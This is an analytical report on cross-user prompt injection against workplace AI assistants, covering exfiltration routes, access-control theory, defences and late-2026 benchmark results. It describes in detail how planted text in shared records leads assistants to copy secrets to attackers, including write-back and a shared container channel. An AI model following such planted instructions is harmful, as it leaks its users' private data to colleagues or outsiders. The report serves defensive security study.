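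The network filter checked that the data was going to an approved address, but not whose account it would end up in. According to SecurityWeek's *Claude AI APIs Can Be Abused for Data Exfiltration*, the attack works only if Claude has network access, which was on by default on certain plans.

An uploaded file can carry far more data than an image address. TechRadar's *Claude can be tricked into sending your private company data to hackers* reports a limit of 30 megabytes per file and the possibility of uploading several files. One file of that size could hold the contents of about a thousand text files of 30,000 characters each.

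The route was still open in January 2026, when PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* used it against Anthropic's own office agent. The stolen file contained financial figures and parts of people's social security numbers. The main demonstration used Claude Haiku, a smaller model, but the route also worked in a separate test with Opus 4.5, which PromptArmor describes as more resistant to injection.

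EchoLeak's SharePoint version exploited the same weakness. Microsoft had approved every address ending in sharepoint.com, including that of the attacker's SharePoint site. A company that permits a popular storage service for its staff is similarly exposed, unless the filter can distinguish the company's account from other accounts.

### A hidden channel between ChatGPT accounts

Check Point's attack on ChatGPT, published in September 2026, used no outside server. ChatGPT runs code for users in containers, which are small isolated environments. Containers belonging to different accounts can't contact each other. But they sometimes need to install software, and OpenAI had them all fetch it from one internal service instead of the open internet.

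That service let a container attach notes to the items it stored, and any other container could read those notes. Check Point turned this into a mailbox:

1. The attacker, using their own ChatGPT account, left a command in a note.
2. A planted instruction made the victim's session look for the note while it was answering an ordinary question.
3. The session carried out the command, which was to fetch email from the victim's connected Gmail account, and wrote the result in another note. It split long results over several notes.
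4. The attacker's session read the notes and put the pieces back together.

TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages* quotes the researchers comparing the service to "a shared clipboard". The victim saw a normal answer to the question.

According to eSecurity Planet, the victim could introduce the planted instruction by pasting in a malicious prompt, opening a shared conversation that contained it, or using a custom version of ChatGPT with the instruction in its settings. The shared conversation most resembles a planted record, though someone still has to get the victim to open it. OpenAI had shut down the internal service by the time Check Point completed its report, so this channel no longer exists.

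OpenAI had cut the containers off from the internet to stop data from leaving, but the stolen data could reach the attacker without leaving OpenAI's systems. The attacker and victim were both customers of the same platform, so the attack needed only a place that one could write to and the other could read.

### Write-back and the lethal trifecta

In write-back, the assistant copies the secret into a record that the attacker can already read. ServiceNow's agents did this when they copied a restricted ticket into the attacker's own ticket. Most workplaces have thousands of such records by design.

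Security advice for AI assistants often starts from what the programmer Simon Willison calls the "lethal trifecta". An assistant is in danger of leaking data when it combines three things:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content
- a way to communicate externally

Removing any one of the three should prevent the leak. Rehberger points out that Microsoft 365 Copilot has access to private data and exposure to untrusted content by default, because it is built to read a user's emails and shared documents. He considers external communication the only one of the three that a developer can realistically control, and says most protective measures therefore focus on it.

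This advice is sound against a stranger, but its third condition is too narrow against a colleague. Suppose Ruth's employer follows the advice. Her assistant has no email tool, can't open web pages and never displays outside images, and the company's network blocks every connection from the assistant to the internet. The assistant can still edit Mallory's onboarding page, and Mallory can still read it. These restrictions remove outside servers and mailboxes from *W*, but leave every internal record that Ruth may edit, including some that Mallory can read.

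For cross-user injection, the third condition should be that the assistant can put data anywhere the planter can read. Willison's wording is sometimes broad enough to cover this. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* gives the third element as "an exfiltration vector", and an onboarding page qualifies. A company misapplies the condition if it reads "external" literally and treats the condition as a rule about internet traffic.

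A network filter sits between the organisation and the outside world. The edit to Mallory's page goes from the assistant's software to the company's own records system, and both may run in the same cloud service, so the edit never passes through the filter. Even if the filter could inspect the edit, it would look like a signed-in administrator changing a page she is allowed to change. Lan and colleagues counted an attack as successful when a request reached the attacker's server, so Mallory's attack would score zero on their measure.

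Write-back also avoids the size limits. A single edit can put all 30,000 characters into a wiki page or a long ticket without encoding them. The models may also be less cautious about write-back than about email, as the agents in *APEX-Harm* were.

This has drawbacks for the planter. The stolen text stays in the record until someone removes it, and other people who can open the page may notice it first. Many systems also keep an edit history that ordinary users can't erase. In Mallory's case, though, that history would list Ruth as the person who pasted in the recovery codes, so an investigator would probably question her before looking at a profile written five weeks earlier.

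Closing this path is harder than blocking a website, because people work together through the things that Ruth may edit and Mallory may read, including comments, calendar entries, shared folders and ticket replies. If the assistant can change sharing settings, it doesn't have to copy anything. It could give Mallory access to account-recovery.docx, and she could then download the file from her own account.

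## Why ordinary access controls permit the attack

Each time someone tries to open or change something, an access-control system settles one question: may this identity perform this action on this object? In a cross-user injection the answer is yes at every step, including the step that puts a secret where the planter can read it. The argument has five premises:

1. A check considers only the identity making the request, the action and the object.
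2. The planter may edit their own record.
3. The assistant acts under the victim's identity.
4. The victim may read both the planter's record and the protected file.
5. The victim may write somewhere that the planter may read.

So every check passes, although the planter, who may not read the file, chose what happened to it.

Security engineers write such rules as an access matrix *M*, with a row for each user and a column for each object. The cell *M*[*u*, *o*] lists what user *u* may do to object *o*.

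| | Planter's profile | Protected file | Shared page | Board minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planter | read, write | none | read | none |
| Victim | read | read | read, write | none |

The attack needs five permissions, and the matrix contains all of them:

- write ∈ *M*[planter, profile]
- read ∈ *M*[victim, profile]
- read ∈ *M*[victim, file]
- write ∈ *M*[victim, page]
- read ∈ *M*[planter, page]

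The planter ends up with the file's contents even though *M*[planter, file] is empty. In Mallory's case, the file held recovery codes and the page was her onboarding checklist. The matrix does limit the attack to files the victim can open. Planted text couldn't get the board minutes, for example, because the victim can't open them either.

Removing any one of the five permissions would stop the attack, but people need all five for their work. The matrix has always allowed the victim to paste the file into the shared page by hand. Organisations accept that risk because they trust the victim's judgement, but an assistant can copy the file there without the victim deciding to.

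Gallo (2026), in *Beyond Proof of Possession*, gives a general version of this argument. Let Obs(*s*) be all the information a check receives about an action *s*, and let *P*(*s*) be its decision. If the decision depends only on that information, then

Obs(*s*) = Obs(*s*′) ⟹ *P*(*s*) = *P*(*s*′)

Suppose an administrator asks the assistant to open a file of recovery codes on Monday, and on Tuesday a planted sentence causes it to open the same file. The account, the key, the action and the file are the same on both days. A check that receives only those facts must allow both requests or refuse both, so changing the permissions cannot block the planted request without also blocking the administrator's. To distinguish them, the check needs some information about how each request came about.

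### The confused deputy

The best-known precedent comes from time-sharing, the old business of renting time on one large computer to many customers. In *The Confused Deputy*, Norm Hardy (1988) tells what he calls a nearly true story from about eleven years earlier, about the time-sharing company Tymshare.

Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates other programs into machine code, in a directory called SYSX. Customers who ran it could name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also stored statistics in SYSX about which language features people used, so Tymshare gave it permission to write to files in that directory. The billing records were in SYSX too. One customer learned the name of the billing file and told the compiler to send the debugging output there. The operating system allowed this because the compiler had permission to write to the file, and the compiler overwrote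 the billing records.

Hardy couldn't blame the code that wrote the output, because it had been correct until Tymshare gave the compiler its extra permission. Blocking file names wouldn't have worked well, because SYSX held other sensitive files and some people might have had good reason to send output there. He thought the underlying problem was that the compiler had authority from two sources, Tymshare and the customer, and no way to specify which one to use.

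Tymshare's first fix was a command that let a program specify which of its two authorities to use. If the compiler then tried to open the billing file on the customer's authority, the attempt would fail. But some programs soon needed more than two authorities, and things other than files also needed protecting. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and grant the right to use it. The compiler would have a capability for the statistics file, and the customer would have to supply another for the debugging output. A customer without a capability for the billing file could not make the compiler write debugging output to it.

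Much of this carries over to AI assistants, where someone who lacks an access right can also benefit from it through a program that has it. A feature that summarises staff profiles does little harm until somebody connects the assistant to the file store, just as the debugging option did little harm until the compiler could write to SYSX.

Naming the authority for each request, the repair for the compiler, would not protect the assistant. The compiler mixed up two authorities, but an assistant working under the victim's sign-in has only one. With Tymshare's command, it could declare that it was opening the recovery codes on the administrator's authority, and the system would correctly allow it. A programmer could also tell from the compiler's code which file name came from the customer. An assistant works out its next action from all the text in its context window, so no line of code shows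 whether a tool call serves the administrator's wish or the planter's.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, adds that authority in these systems passes through several people and programs. It also notes that the hostile request arrives inside a document or an email, whereas Hardy's customer gave the compiler an explicit command.

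Hardy also mentions the Trojan horse, which is arguably a closer match. A program runs with the rights of the person who runs it, and a Trojan horse does something useful while secretly misusing those rights. An assistant that reads planted text misuses its user's rights in much the same way, but the attacker only has to write a paragraph that a trusted program will read, rather than get people to run a malicious program.

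Recent definitions disagree on whether this is a confused deputy attack. *Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) sets four conditions: a user lacks a privilege, a deputy has it, the user sends the deputy a request, and the deputy uses the privilege as a result. An attacker who plants an instruction in a profile meets these conditions if the planted text counts as a request. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) uses the term only when the signed-in user who started the task lacks the permission. In a cross-user injection, that user is the victim and has the permission, so the paper would class the attack as indirect prompt injection.

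How we define the confused deputy affects which fix looks right. Under Siu and colleagues' definition, the fix is for an agent to use the permissions of the person it serves. Microsoft's Copilot already does this, which is the third premise of the argument above.

Capabilities could still help if, before the assistant read any profiles, the software gave it references to the new joiners' profiles and nothing else. But somebody would have to choose those references. Hardy's customers did so when they named an output file, but an administrator who types "summarise the recent joiners" hasn't named any files. Surapani and colleagues found no agent framework in their sources that applied the capability approach from end to end.

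### What the usual controls stop

Most organisations assign permissions by role, with one set for sales staff and another for administrators. Roles stop a sales assistant from opening the recovery codes directly, but *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) points out that they don't stop someone with few privileges from planting instructions in a low-sensitivity document that a model later reads. The paper favours newer systems that also weigh the user's current question and the sensitivity of the content. Such a system might refuse to open the recovery codes during a request about new staff, but it would still let the model read the planted profile, which is relevant to the request and not sensitive.

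Rules that depend on a task's purpose also need reliable information about what that purpose is. Surapani and colleagues warn that if the model supplies this information, the decision relies on the program that the rule is supposed to control.

With row-level rules, the database adds a condition to each query so that users get only the rows they may see. *Beyond Similarity Search* (2026) compared these rules with filters in application code, using a simulation that included typical programming errors. The filters leaked data in two of 1,000 queries and the row-level rules in none. That difference is weak evidence by itself, but there is good reason to expect it, since a programmer can't forget a condition that the database always adds. Row-level rules keep one team's rows from another, but they don't block an injection in a colleague's profile, because the victim is entitled to see that row.

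Search needs a similar control because it ranks records by relevance, regardless of who may read them. Arceo and Narsing (2026), in *Securing the Agent*, write the remedy as a formula. For a question *q* from user *u*, the software should return only

{*d* : relevance(*q*, *d*) > *θ* and *P*(*u*, *d*) = permit}

where *d* is a document, *θ* is a minimum relevance and *P* is the permission check. They tested this on 300 synthetic documents, divided equally among three groups of users called finance, engineering and legal. Each group counted as a separate tenant, the usual term for a customer or department that shares a system with others. The researchers sent 300 queries on behalf of users in one group that sought another group's documents. Without the check, 98% to 100% of the queries returned at least one forbidden passage. With the check, none did.

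Arceo and Narsing also sent 90 queries that contained injections. Without the check, 62% to 80% of them retrieved another group's data, and with it none did. They conclude that the defence resists prompt injection no matter how the model behaves. This is right when the attacker is the person asking the question, because a model can't reveal a document it never received.

Permission-filtered retrieval protects files from a curious reader, but against a malicious writer it protects only the files that the victim can't open. The check *P*(*u*, *d*) depends on whether user *u* may read document *d*, not on who wrote it. A planted profile passes because the administrator may read it, and the recovery codes that the assistant fetches next pass for the same reason. The check gives the most privileged users the least protection, because it removes almost nothing from an administrator's results.

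The timing of the filter matters too. *Protection Is Not One Event* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) surveys 118 studies of defences for retrieval systems. In one of them, a system that fetched passages before checking permissions exposed forbidden text in 86.1% of queries. Arceo and Narsing also filtered after the search on one type of database and leaked nothing, presumably because the filter ran before any text reached the model. But with 50,000 passages stored, the right ones almost never appeared in the top five, because other groups' documents had taken those places.

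The survey also suggests that researchers have paid little attention to the combination of a malicious writer and a privileged reader. The 26 access control studies it covers measured whether a system retrieved restricted documents or used them in answers. Another 47 studies, on poisoning, injection and attribution, measured outcomes such as wrong answers and hijacked instructions, but none recorded an attacker recovering protected text despite the defence. Neither group directly covers an attack in which planted text leads to a disclosure.

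Separating customers' data stops an attacker at one company from planting text that another company's assistant will retrieve, but it doesn't stop attacks between colleagues. Help desks are a deliberate exception to this separation because they have to accept text from outsiders.

Strong sign-in, such as a password combined with a code from a phone, keeps out someone who has stolen a password, but in this attack the planter and the victim both sign in as themselves. Some systems also tie an access token to a secret key so that a thief can't reuse a copied token. According to Surapani and colleagues, this doesn't prove that the model chose a tool for an authorised purpose. Similarly, they say that a permission attached to an ordinary token, such as "email.send", allows a program to send email but doesn't specify the recipient, the content or the task.

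Data-loss scanning searches outgoing text for things like card numbers or passages copied from confidential files, so it can catch an attack that copies a file word for word. Liu and colleagues tested a simple version that removed any text matching short sequences from a protected source. It eliminated long copied passages, but an attacker who could ask three questions, adapting each to the previous answers, still recovered 48.3% of the hidden facts from Qwen3-8B, a small open model. The facts survived because the model could paraphrase them. This figure is an imperfect guide to planted attacks, because the attacker in the test questioned the model directly, while a planter may get only one attempt. A scanner at the edge of the company's network would also miss write-back.

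Audit logs help after an attack, but they would show the administrator's name, as would the edit history of Mallory's page. Surapani and colleagues cite a 2026 industry survey in which only 28% of organisations could trace agents' actions to a responsible human in all their systems. Even those organisations would trace the agent's actions in a cross-user injection to the victim.

To find out who planted the injection, an investigator needs the text that was in the model's context window at the time. David C suggests logging enough to spot suspicious activity, potentially including the model's full input and output and its tool calls. He adds that attackers will probably have to refine their attempts, so repeated failed tool calls may give early warning. But a full log contains another copy of everything the assistants have read, including secrets, so the company has to protect the log too.

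### Giving the assistant fewer rights

Under the principle of least privilege, each person and program has only the rights their work requires. Applying it shrinks the privilege gap and is clearly worthwhile for most employees. Someone who has moved from payroll to marketing no longer needs the salary file, so removing their access to it does not hinder their work.

Administrators' access is harder to restrict, because their job is to reset accounts, restore files and change permissions. An administrator without access to the recovery codes can't recover anyone's account.

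Granting such rights only for a short time gives partial protection. Surapani and colleagues describe just-in-time rights, which a system issues when a particular action requires them. If an administrator has access to the recovery codes for two hours in a 40-hour week, a request for a staff summary made at a random moment during that week has a 5% chance of falling within those two hours. This protection disappears if the assistant can obtain extra rights without a person's approval, because planted text can make it ask for them.

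Surapani and colleagues also apply least privilege to each step of a task. A system can limit which tools the assistant has, which files or recipients it can name in a call, and how much of a result the model receives. An assistant that only summarises new staff needs no tool for opening files. But an administrator who uses one assistant for everything will eventually need that tool, so the software must check whether the current request justifies it.

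The assistant could instead have its own identity, *A*, with few rights. As with a service account, the planter can then gain at most Acc(*A*) − Acc(planter). This set can be empty for an assistant that answers questions about company policy, because *A* only needs to read documents that are open to all staff. This fully solves the problem for such tasks, but the same assistant can't summarise an administrator's email or unlock an account. If the company keeps adding rights to make the assistant more useful, the assistant may end up with more rights than some of its users have, which recreates Hardy's original problem. Siu and colleagues give the example of an employee who can't open the personnel database but gets everyone's salaries by asking an agent that can.

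A company can avoid that by allowing an action only if both the user and the assistant's identity have the right to it:

Acc(user) ∩ Acc(*A*)

Under this rule, the employee can't get the salaries, and an attacker can't use planted text to get anything outside Acc(*A*). But an assistant that helps with account recovery still needs the recovery codes in Acc(*A*), so the rule doesn't protect the most sensitive tasks.

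### Frameworks that check the tool but not the call

The argument so far assumes that something checks each action, but the ready-made frameworks developers often use to build agents may not include such a check. In *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, Mellafe Zuvic (2026) examined the public code of LangChain, LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which handles payments. The audit looked at what each framework does between receiving a tool call from the model and running the tool.

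LangChain, LlamaIndex and Stripe's toolkit all let a developer choose which tools an agent has, which Mellafe Zuvic calls capability gating. By default, none of them checks whether the specific values in a call are authorised. For example, gating determines whether an agent can issue refunds, but not whether it may refund a particular amount to a particular account. LangChain and LlamaIndex look up the tool by name and run it with the values the model supplied. Stripe's toolkit also limits the agent to a list of permitted actions and the scope of its access key, but within those limits it forwards the amount and customer the model chose.

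Mellafe Zuvic tested the gap with a prepared tool call that changed a merchant's payout account to an attacker's. LangChain's default process executed the call on a simulated payment system. The same call then went through ScopeGate, Mellafe Zuvic's program, which checks each call against rules the operator wrote in advance. ScopeGate blocked it because the attacker's account wasn't on the list of verified accounts.

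ScopeGate also refused all 48 prepared attempts to get around it, such as using disguised characters in a tool's name. These tests exposed a fault in an earlier version, which had accepted a payment whose amount was not a number. In a further test, an AI attacker received the reason for each refusal and tried again, for 40 rounds. ScopeGate blocked all 29 unauthorised calls it made.

In a control test, ScopeGate allowed all ten legitimate calls. Ten calls are too few to show that wrong refusals are rare, because a program that wrongly refused one legitimate call in five would still allow all ten about one time in ten.

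The audit covers defaults in public code. Developers can add human approval to LangChain, and Stripe may run further checks on its own servers, which Mellafe Zuvic didn't examine. The fault the audit found also differs from the one in the access matrix. A company's file store normally does check whether the administrator may open a file, and in a cross-user injection that check passes.

ScopeGate suits payouts because a merchant has only a few correct accounts, which the operator can list. Listing the files that an administrator's assistant may open would be harder, because a list long enough not to interfere with ordinary work would include the recovery codes. Mellafe Zuvic also requires the rules to stay fixed for the whole conversation and never to come from a model's output. Planted text therefore can't change them, but they also can't adapt to what the administrator has just asked for.

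### Adding the request to the check

*Proof-of-Continuity* proposes giving each request a set of rights at the start, *C*₀. As the work passes from one program to another, each step may keep those rights or lose some of them, but it may not gain any:

*C*ₙ ⊆ … ⊆ *C*₁ ⊆ *C*₀

This would have blocked Hardy's customer, who had no right to write to the billing file. The compiler had that right but couldn't have used it for the customer's request.

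Whether this model blocks a planted profile depends on what *C*₀ contains. If it contains only the right to read the profiles of recent joiners, the assistant can't open the recovery codes. But an ordinary sign-in gives *C*₀ everything the administrator may do, which permits every step of the attack. Gallo extends this model by also restricting which programs may continue a request, but that doesn't help when the assistant that opens the file is the one the administrator chose to use.

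Siu and colleagues bring the purpose of the request into the definition. They call an action secure only if it meets four conditions:

- The agent is pursuing an objective that it is allowed to pursue.
- The action serves that objective.
- The instructions behind the action come from an authorised source.
- The data goes only where its permissions allow.

Opening the recovery codes fails the second condition because a summary of new staff doesn't require them, and copying them to the attacker's page fails the fourth.

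To test the third condition, software would have to identify which text in the context window caused an action. Siu and colleagues assume an ideal function that does this and describe building one as an open problem in interpretability, the study of how models work internally. Existing methods give only rough approximations.

The formal version of the third condition is also weaker than its description. In the description, a recipe website tells a shopping agent which payment card to use. This counts as a violation, even though paying serves the user's task, because only the user should choose the card. But the formula allows an instruction from an unauthorised source whenever the resulting action serves the task. The second condition already requires every action to serve the task, so the third never rules out anything that the second allows.

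In cross-user injection, an attacker can plant a request that fits the user's task, such as including starting salaries in a summary of new staff. Siu and colleagues' framework may also treat the staff directory as an authorised source, as it does the pantry database in its cooking example. They acknowledge that they don't fully address agents that work for several people with different rights.

### Authorisation failure or model failure

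*Delegation Without Trust* (2026) sums up the confused deputy: "The agent is authorized; the use is not intended." People disagree about whether to call this a failure of authorisation or of the model.

Surapani and colleagues argue that the fault lies in authorisation rather than in how the model understands language. On their account, the damage depends on what the model can do once it has been fooled, and engineers can limit that without predicting the attacker's wording. Treating the fault as one of language would instead call for better detectors, which attackers would keep trying to evade with new wordings. They want software to treat a model's tool call as a proposal and check it against a record of who delegated authority to whom and a record of where each piece of content came from. In a cross-user injection, the authority traces back to the victim and the injected content to the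 person who planted it.

*When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (2026) describes evaluations in which content from coworkers or customers redirected an assistant's use of its user's tools. It similarly classifies these failures as breakdowns in the control of authority and resources.

The attack can be seen as a failure of the model because all the permissions are correct. A human secretary with the same access would read the same profile and ignore or report the planted request. A better model can also remove the harm without any change to the permissions, as GPT-6 Astra did when it ignored every planted text in *APEX-Harm*. Checking the purpose of each access may not solve the problem either. The software probably needs a language model to judge whether opening a file serves a user's request written in ordinary English, and planted text might mislead that model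 too.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) lists the confused deputy as an authorisation failure, but says AI agents are especially prone to it because models tend to trust the text they receive and aren't generally trained to question the authority behind a request.

The authorisation view is more useful to a company setting up an assistant, because the company can remove a file-opening tool today but usually can't retrain the model. The term "authorisation" can mislead, though, if it suggests that somebody set the permissions incorrectly, because an auditor who compared each person's rights with their job would find nothing to correct.

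## Whether models can be relied on to ignore planted instructions

The simplest fix for Mallory's attack would be a model that ignores the request in her profile. GPT-6 Astra never acted on planted text in its 30 *APEX-Harm* runs, though its results in other tests are less reassuring. Developers try to make models ignore planted text by training them to rank the sources of instructions, marking retrieved text as data, and screening that text with a separate program.

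### Ranking, marking and screening

The software around a model splits its input into blocks and tags each with a role, such as "system", "user" or "tool". Developers train the model to treat these roles as a ranking, called the "instruction hierarchy". As Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) explain in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, system prompts outrank users' messages, and the model should use tool output as information but never follow instructions in it. A retrieved profile arrives as tool output, so Mallory's request has no authority under this ranking, however she words it.

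Models learn the ranking from examples of attacks and the right responses to them. OpenAI now produces many of the attacks automatically. It trained a model called GPT-Red to attack other models, then used GPT-Red's injections to train GPT-5.6.

Ranking instructions is most useful when two of them conflict. If Mallory's text asks the assistant to include starting salaries in a summary of new staff, the request doesn't contradict anything Ruth said, so the model may treat it as helpful detail about the task.

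Marking is meant to show the model which text is data. Besides delimiters and warnings, developers use "prompt sandwiching", which repeats the user's request after the retrieved text to keep the model focused on it. Ranking depends on marking, because a model can give tool output the lowest priority only if it can tell which text is tool output.

Screening uses a separate classifier, usually a much smaller model than the assistant's, to read each record first and block anything that looks like an injection. Meta's LlamaFirewall combines a classifier with a second program that audits the agent. According to VentureBeat, together they cut the attack success rate on the AgentDojo benchmark from 17.6% to 1.75%. But Costello's planted ticket got through even though ServiceNow's protection was switched on.

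A classifier that screens for planted instructions also has trouble with text that would be harmless in another setting. A sentence asking staff to log a certain kind of change could be an attack or a real company policy, and a classifier that blocks all such sentences will block many legitimate records.

### Role confusion

Ye and colleagues think marking is unreliable. They hypothesize that a model infers who is speaking mainly from how a passage sounds, so the model treats text that sounds like the user as having the user's authority, whatever its tag. They call this role confusion.

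To test this, they needed to measure which role a model internally assigns to a passage. They wrapped each passage of ordinary web text in five different role tags in turn, then trained a simple classifier, called a "role probe", to identify the tag from the model's internal activity. Because the words were the same each time, the probe could learn only from the tag's effect on that activity.

The researchers next relabelled the users' messages in 200 real conversations as tool output. In four open models, the probes still gave these messages an average probability of 76% to 88% of being user text, and never more than 20% of being tool output. If the models went by the tags, the probability of tool output should have been close to 100%.

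The probes also predicted which attacks would work. In each of 1,000 attempts, an agent summarised a web page containing the same request to send out a secret file, presented in one of 212 ways. Some versions simply claimed that the request came from the user. The attack succeeded in 2% of attempts in the group where the request registered least strongly as user text, and in 70% in the group where it registered most strongly.

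The link between sounding like a user and succeeding held when Ye and colleagues controlled for the role each version claimed. This makes it less likely that the persuasive versions worked for some other reason and only happened to sound like a user. In a separate experiment, they planted text that imitated a model's private reasoning, then rewrote it in a different style while keeping the argument. The attack's success rate fell from 61% to 10%, which is good evidence that style itself matters.

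They probed only models with 20 to 120 billion parameters, so the leading models of late 2026 may separate roles better. If the leading models don't, their resistance comes mostly from recognising familiar attacks. Some older results are consistent with this explanation. In *Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents*, Alizadeh, Samei and colleagues (2025) planted requests in the data that a simulated banking assistant read. A request for only the user's password failed on every model but one. A similar request for other personal details succeeded 93% of the time with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Both requests came from the same untrusted source, so the models apparently reacted to the word "password" rather than to the source. Familiarity may also partly explain why standard benchmark wording in documents almost never worked in MURMUR's comparison.

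### Results in late 2026

PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, published in November 2026, compares 22 models on office work. It takes tasks from GDPval, a benchmark of professional work, and adds attacks based on ones PromptArmor has found in real products. One task is to analyse a bond portfolio and recommend a trading strategy. The attackers' goals include stealing data, installing ransomware and making unauthorised changes. The table shows 14 of the models, with 95% confidence intervals.

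| Model | Developer | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | 2.4% ± 2.2 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 4.3% ± 2.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 7.6% ± 3.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 10.0% ± 4.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 10.0% ± 4.2 |
| Muse Wonder | Meta | 15.2% ± 5.1 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | Google | 22.4% ± 5.9 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | Alibaba | 30.5% ± 6.5 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | 31.4% ± 6.6 |
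| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 33.3% ± 6.7 |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 33.3% ± 6.7 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | 50.0% ± 7.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813 | DeepSeek | 51.4% ± 7.1 |
| Grok 4.5 | xAI | 91.4% ± 4.0 |

Attacks succeeded in 34.9% of cases across the 21 models in the original release. OpenAI and xAI both improved greatly from one model to the next, but Kimi K3.1 Pro did worse than Kimi K3, so a company can't assume that an upgrade will make its assistant safer.

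PromptArmor sells AI security services and promotes the benchmark by citing its high attack success rates, so it had a reason to pick attacks that work. The figures are best read as results against effective attacks, not typical ones. All the models ran at medium reasoning effort, and some might resist attacks better at a higher setting.

The intervals are probably too narrow. The percentages are consistent with 210 runs per model, which would be 42 cases run five times each. Running one case five times gives less information than running five different cases. The gap between Google's two models could easily be due to chance.

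OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports much lower attack success rates. In OpenAI's tests of indirect injection, Astra resisted 99.79% of attacks, up from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI runs these tests with GPT-Red, which it also used in training, so the results partly measure resistance to an attacker Astra was trained against. In another test, OpenAI left instructions on a simulated message board, including some to disclose private information. GPT-5.6 Sol followed them in 52% of runs and Astra in none.

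The card also reports an outside test by the security company Gray Swan, using 1,810 attacks collected in public contests. With 15 attempts per scenario, at least one attack succeeded against Astra an estimated 8.5% of the time, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's perfect record in *APEX-Harm* doesn't contradict these results, because a model that failed 7.6% of the time, as Astra did in *FrontierBreach*, would still complete 30 runs without a failure about one time in eleven.

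Anthropic's progress has been uneven. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that Mythos 5 and its safeguards had become less effective at blocking injections, and that the card disclosed this quietly beneath a reassuring headline. In July 2026 Anthropic's Boris Cherny called the newly released Opus 5 "our least prompt injectable model yet" (quoted in Willison, 2026). *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review of the card Anthropic published in September, reports a further improvement but says Mythos 5.1 was relatively weak at rejecting claims of authorisation it couldn't verify. A colleague can make such claims more believably than a stranger, because they know who runs the company's systems and how those people write.

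Outside tests suggest that Google's models have become better at resisting planted instructions. Gray Swan's *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised* describes an earlier contest in which Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most vulnerable of 13 models. In *FrontierBreach*, Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest rate of successful attacks. The tests differ too much to compare their percentages, but the move from last place to first is probably more than luck.

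### Fixed attacks and attackers who adapt

A benchmark with a fixed set of attacks measures an average, while an attacker needs only one text that works. If *s*(*x*) is the chance that planted text *x* succeeds, *D* is the benchmark's set of texts and *X* is everything an attacker could write, then

benchmark rate = (1/|*D*|) Σ *s*(*x*) over all *x* in *D*

best attack = max *s*(*x*) over all *x* in *X*

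If 99 of a benchmark's 100 planted texts never work and one always does, the measured attack success rate is 1%, but an attacker who finds the working text succeeds every time. If developers train the model on all 100, the measured rate may fall to zero while other texts outside the benchmark still work.

The main evidence that this happens comes from *The Attacker Moves Second*, by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), whose team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They attacked 12 published defences, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero. Some defences dealt with jailbreaks, where users try to get forbidden answers for themselves, and the rest with prompt injection.

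Their automated attacks run in a loop. A program proposes some texts, tries them on the defended model, scores the results and uses the best ones to write the next batch. This was enough to defeat every kind of model-side defence:

- Spotlighting, a marking method, and prompt sandwiching held standard attacks to rates as low as 1%. Against the adaptive attack, both failed more than 95% of the time.
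- MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injection, had reported 2% on AgentDojo. The adaptive attack reached 96%.
- Three screening classifiers failed more than 90% of the time and a fourth 71%. One of the three was PromptGuard, from the same family as the classifier in LlamaFirewall.

Many of the successful texts didn't look hostile. One that worked against prompt sandwiching, which repeats the user's request after the retrieved data, presented the attacker's task as a step the assistant had to complete before it could do what the user wanted. Repeating the request doesn't help much against this, because the model handles the attacker's task as part of that request.

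People did even better than the programs. The researchers ran a contest with more than 500 participants, who collectively succeeded in all of a selected set of scenarios, while the automated search succeeded in 69% of them.

Unlike Mallory, these attackers could try as often as they liked and see what happened, and the automated attack on the classifiers even received the classifier's confidence score. Mallory can't watch Ruth's conversation, but she probably has the same assistant at work and can test her text on it. She can ask it to summarise recent joiners and see whether it tries to open the recovery file. The software will block it, but the attempt shows that the text works. An outsider sending an email usually can't test on the company's own set-up. Mallory's tests would leave failed tool calls in the logs under her own name, where anyone checking could find them.

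The 2025 study doesn't show that a current model would fail 90% of the time. Nasr and colleagues criticise training on a fixed collection of attacks, and point out that image classifiers became meaningfully robust only when developers generated new attacks during training. OpenAI's method is closer to this second approach because, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, it trained GPT-Red through self-play, where an attacking model improves by competing against defenders.

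Gray Swan's contest tested stronger models against human attackers. Over three weeks, 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts on 13 models in 41 scenarios. An attempt counted as a success only if the agent did the harmful thing and hid it from the user, as in Ruth's case. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates are far below the 2025 figures, but 0.5% is still about 100 successful attacks if each model faced an equal share of the attempts.

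### Repeated exposure

If planted text in a profile works in 1% of readings, its chance of working at least once in 100 independent readings is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63, or about 63%

The table gives the same calculation for other rates. The 0.21% row uses Astra's failure rate on OpenAI's internal tests. It is only an illustration, because that rate is an average over many attacks and is weak evidence of how often any particular one would succeed.

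| Chance per reading | 10 readings | 100 readings | 1,000 readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 63% | almost 100% |
| 0.21% | 2% | 19% | 88% |
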